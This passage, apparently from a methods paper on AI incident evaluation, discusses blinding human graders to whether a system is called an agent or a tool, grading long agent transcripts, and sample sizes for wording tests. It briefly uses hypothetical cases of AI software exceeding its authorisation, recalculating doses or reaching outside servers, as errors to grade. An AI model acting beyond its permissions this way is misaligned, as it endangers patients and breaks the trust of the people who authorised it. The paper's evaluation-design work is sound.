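An audit must usually also name someone to fix the problem, which should be a separate question. A hospital may have to correct its software even if the developer was more at fault. If the only question on the form is "Who is responsible?", some graders will name whoever was at fault and others will name whoever should fix the problem.

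### Whether autonomy belongs in a severity rating

Someone could object that graders need to know how autonomous a system is to judge how severe its errors are. A system that acts without supervision can do harm before anyone steps in, and one that has exceeded its permissions once may do so again. If the protocol hides these facts, graders will underrate the severity of the errors.

Some of this information concerns the consequences of an error, and graders should have it from the start. For example, a wrong dose is more dangerous if the nurse gives it without checking the record. The team can tell graders in the first stage that the nurse doesn't check, without calling the software an agent or a tool.

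The protocol withholds facts about the system's role only until graders have scored the failure once. Suppose they give the wrong dose an average severity of 6.0. They then learn that the hospital had not authorised the software to recalculate doses, so other summaries may contain similar errors, and the average rises to 7.5. Readers of the report can see that the role facts added 1.5 points. In a single-stage evaluation, they would see only the 7.5 and could not separate the effect of the facts from the effect of a word such as "agent".

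Graders who have already given a 6 may be reluctant to move far from it. The team can estimate this effect by giving a randomly chosen group all the information at once. If that group's average is 8.0, giving an early rating probably lowered the others' final ratings by about half a point. The group must be large enough that a gap of this size is unlikely to be due to chance.

### Long transcripts

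The two-stage design works best with a short output that graders can judge by itself. It works poorly for a long transcript of an agent's actions, which reveals much of what the first stage is supposed to hide. Graders will see plans, commands and perhaps phrases such as "I decided". Such human-like cues can shape their impression of a system even when it has no label.

Whether an action is an error often also depends on the system's role, such as what it was authorised to do. Opening a file on another company's server is harmless with the company's permission and a serious breach without it. A grader who doesn't know what people authorised can't detect the failure.

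The team can solve part of this by turning the authorisation into a grading rule: "Flag any command that reaches a system outside this list." Graders can apply the rule without being told whether the AI system is called an agent or a tool. The team can still withhold from them who set the goal.

A protocol could also have one group turn the transcript into a timeline of commands and their effects, and ask a second group to rate severity from the timeline. But the first group would see the full transcript, and its wording could bias the second. The timeline might also leave out the message that explains why a command mattered. For a serious incident, it seems better to show graders the full transcript and admit that the first stage was not blind.

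Live red-teaming has no blind first stage, because red-teamers must interact with a system to attack it. They can still receive the list of facts instead of a label. In NIST's questionnaire, red-teamers report how many attacks they tried, how many worked and what strategy they had in mind. A team can use these answers to tell whether a high number of failures came from a weak system or from more attempts.

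Whatever the format, the team should ask graders at the end what they thought had produced each output. If graders named the right one of four systems 70% of the time, when guessing would give 25%, the blinding failed.

### Testing an evaluation's own wording

A team can also measure whether calling the system an agent or a tool changes the grades it gets. The label-swap test does this for an LLM judge. For human graders, the team can randomly assign each person to an agent or a tool version of the same instructions. Testing people takes far more planning, because they cannot grade the same output hundreds of times as if they had never seen it.

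The number of graders needed in each group is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² ÷ δ² ≈ 15.7 × σ² ÷ δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of graders' scores, and δ is the smallest difference the team wants to detect. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, and the 2 accounts for uncertainty in both groups' averages.

Suppose the team measures error detection with F1, and σ is 0.22, roughly the spread that the managers' results imply. To detect a difference of 0.05, the team needs 15.7 × 0.0484 ÷ 0.0025, or about 300 graders in each group. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter false-alarm risk of 0.5% for new findings, which raises the number to about 520.

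Wording may affect only some graders, such as the roughly 23% of managers whose firms had AI agents on the organisation chart. If the team can identify such people in advance, it needs about 300 of them in each group, which means recruiting about 1,300 graders per group from the general pool. Showing that they respond differently from everyone else takes about 1,700 graders per group.

If the team cannot tell which graders are affected, it needs many more graders. An effect of 0.05 in 23% of graders averages only 0.0115 across all graders, and detecting that would take about 5,700 graders per group.

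The team can reduce these numbers by having each grader work under both wordings, on different outputs. Half the graders see set A with the agent wording and set B with the tool wording, and the other half see the reverse, so a difference in difficulty between the sets cancels out. Some graders are stricter or more careful than others, but that affects both of a grader's scores and largely disappears when the team subtracts one from the other. The total number of graders becomes:

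N = 15.7 × σ² × (1 − ρ) ÷ δ²

The new term, ρ, is the correlation between a grader's two scores. The table assumes a correlation of 0.5.

| Effect to detect | Total graders, one wording each | Total graders, both wordings each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 on average | 610 | 150 |
| 0.05 among an identifiable 23% | 2,600 | 660 |
| 0.05 among an unidentifiable 23% | 11,500 | 2,900 |

The number of graders falls by three-quarters, but each now reviews two sets instead of one, so the total work falls by half. The saving also depends on the correlation. If the correlation were only 0.2, the first row would need about 240 graders.

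Graders who see both wordings may notice the change and guess the purpose of the test, or the first description may still influence them when they read the second. The team should randomise which wording comes first and also compare the wordings using only each grader's first set of scores, which no earlier wording can have influenced. That comparison will be less precise, but if it differs greatly from the full result, seeing both wordings may have affected the scores.

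The analysis also has to account for variation among both graders and outputs, because 150 people who review the same ten outputs provide little evidence about other outputs. Statisticians use mixed models for such data. NIST has demonstrated them on the benchmark scores of 22 language models, and the same approach would work with graders in place of the language models.

A non-significant result does not prove that the wording is harmless. The team should decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, then check whether the confidence interval excludes differences of that size. With 300 graders per group, the margin of error is about 0.035. An observed difference of 0.01 would then rule out an effect as large as 0.05 in either direction, but a difference of 0.03 would not.

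Few red teams or auditors have even 150 graders. Several organisations could share one test, using the same outputs and instructions, and each adopt the wording that performed best. Planted errors show which wording is best for error detection, but severity ratings have no known correct answers to check against. If the average severity rating is 7.9 with the agent wording and 7.6 with the tool wording, the test shows that wording affects the ratings but not which rating is right. The team should therefore grade with the list of facts and report the 0.3-point gap as part of the uncertainty.
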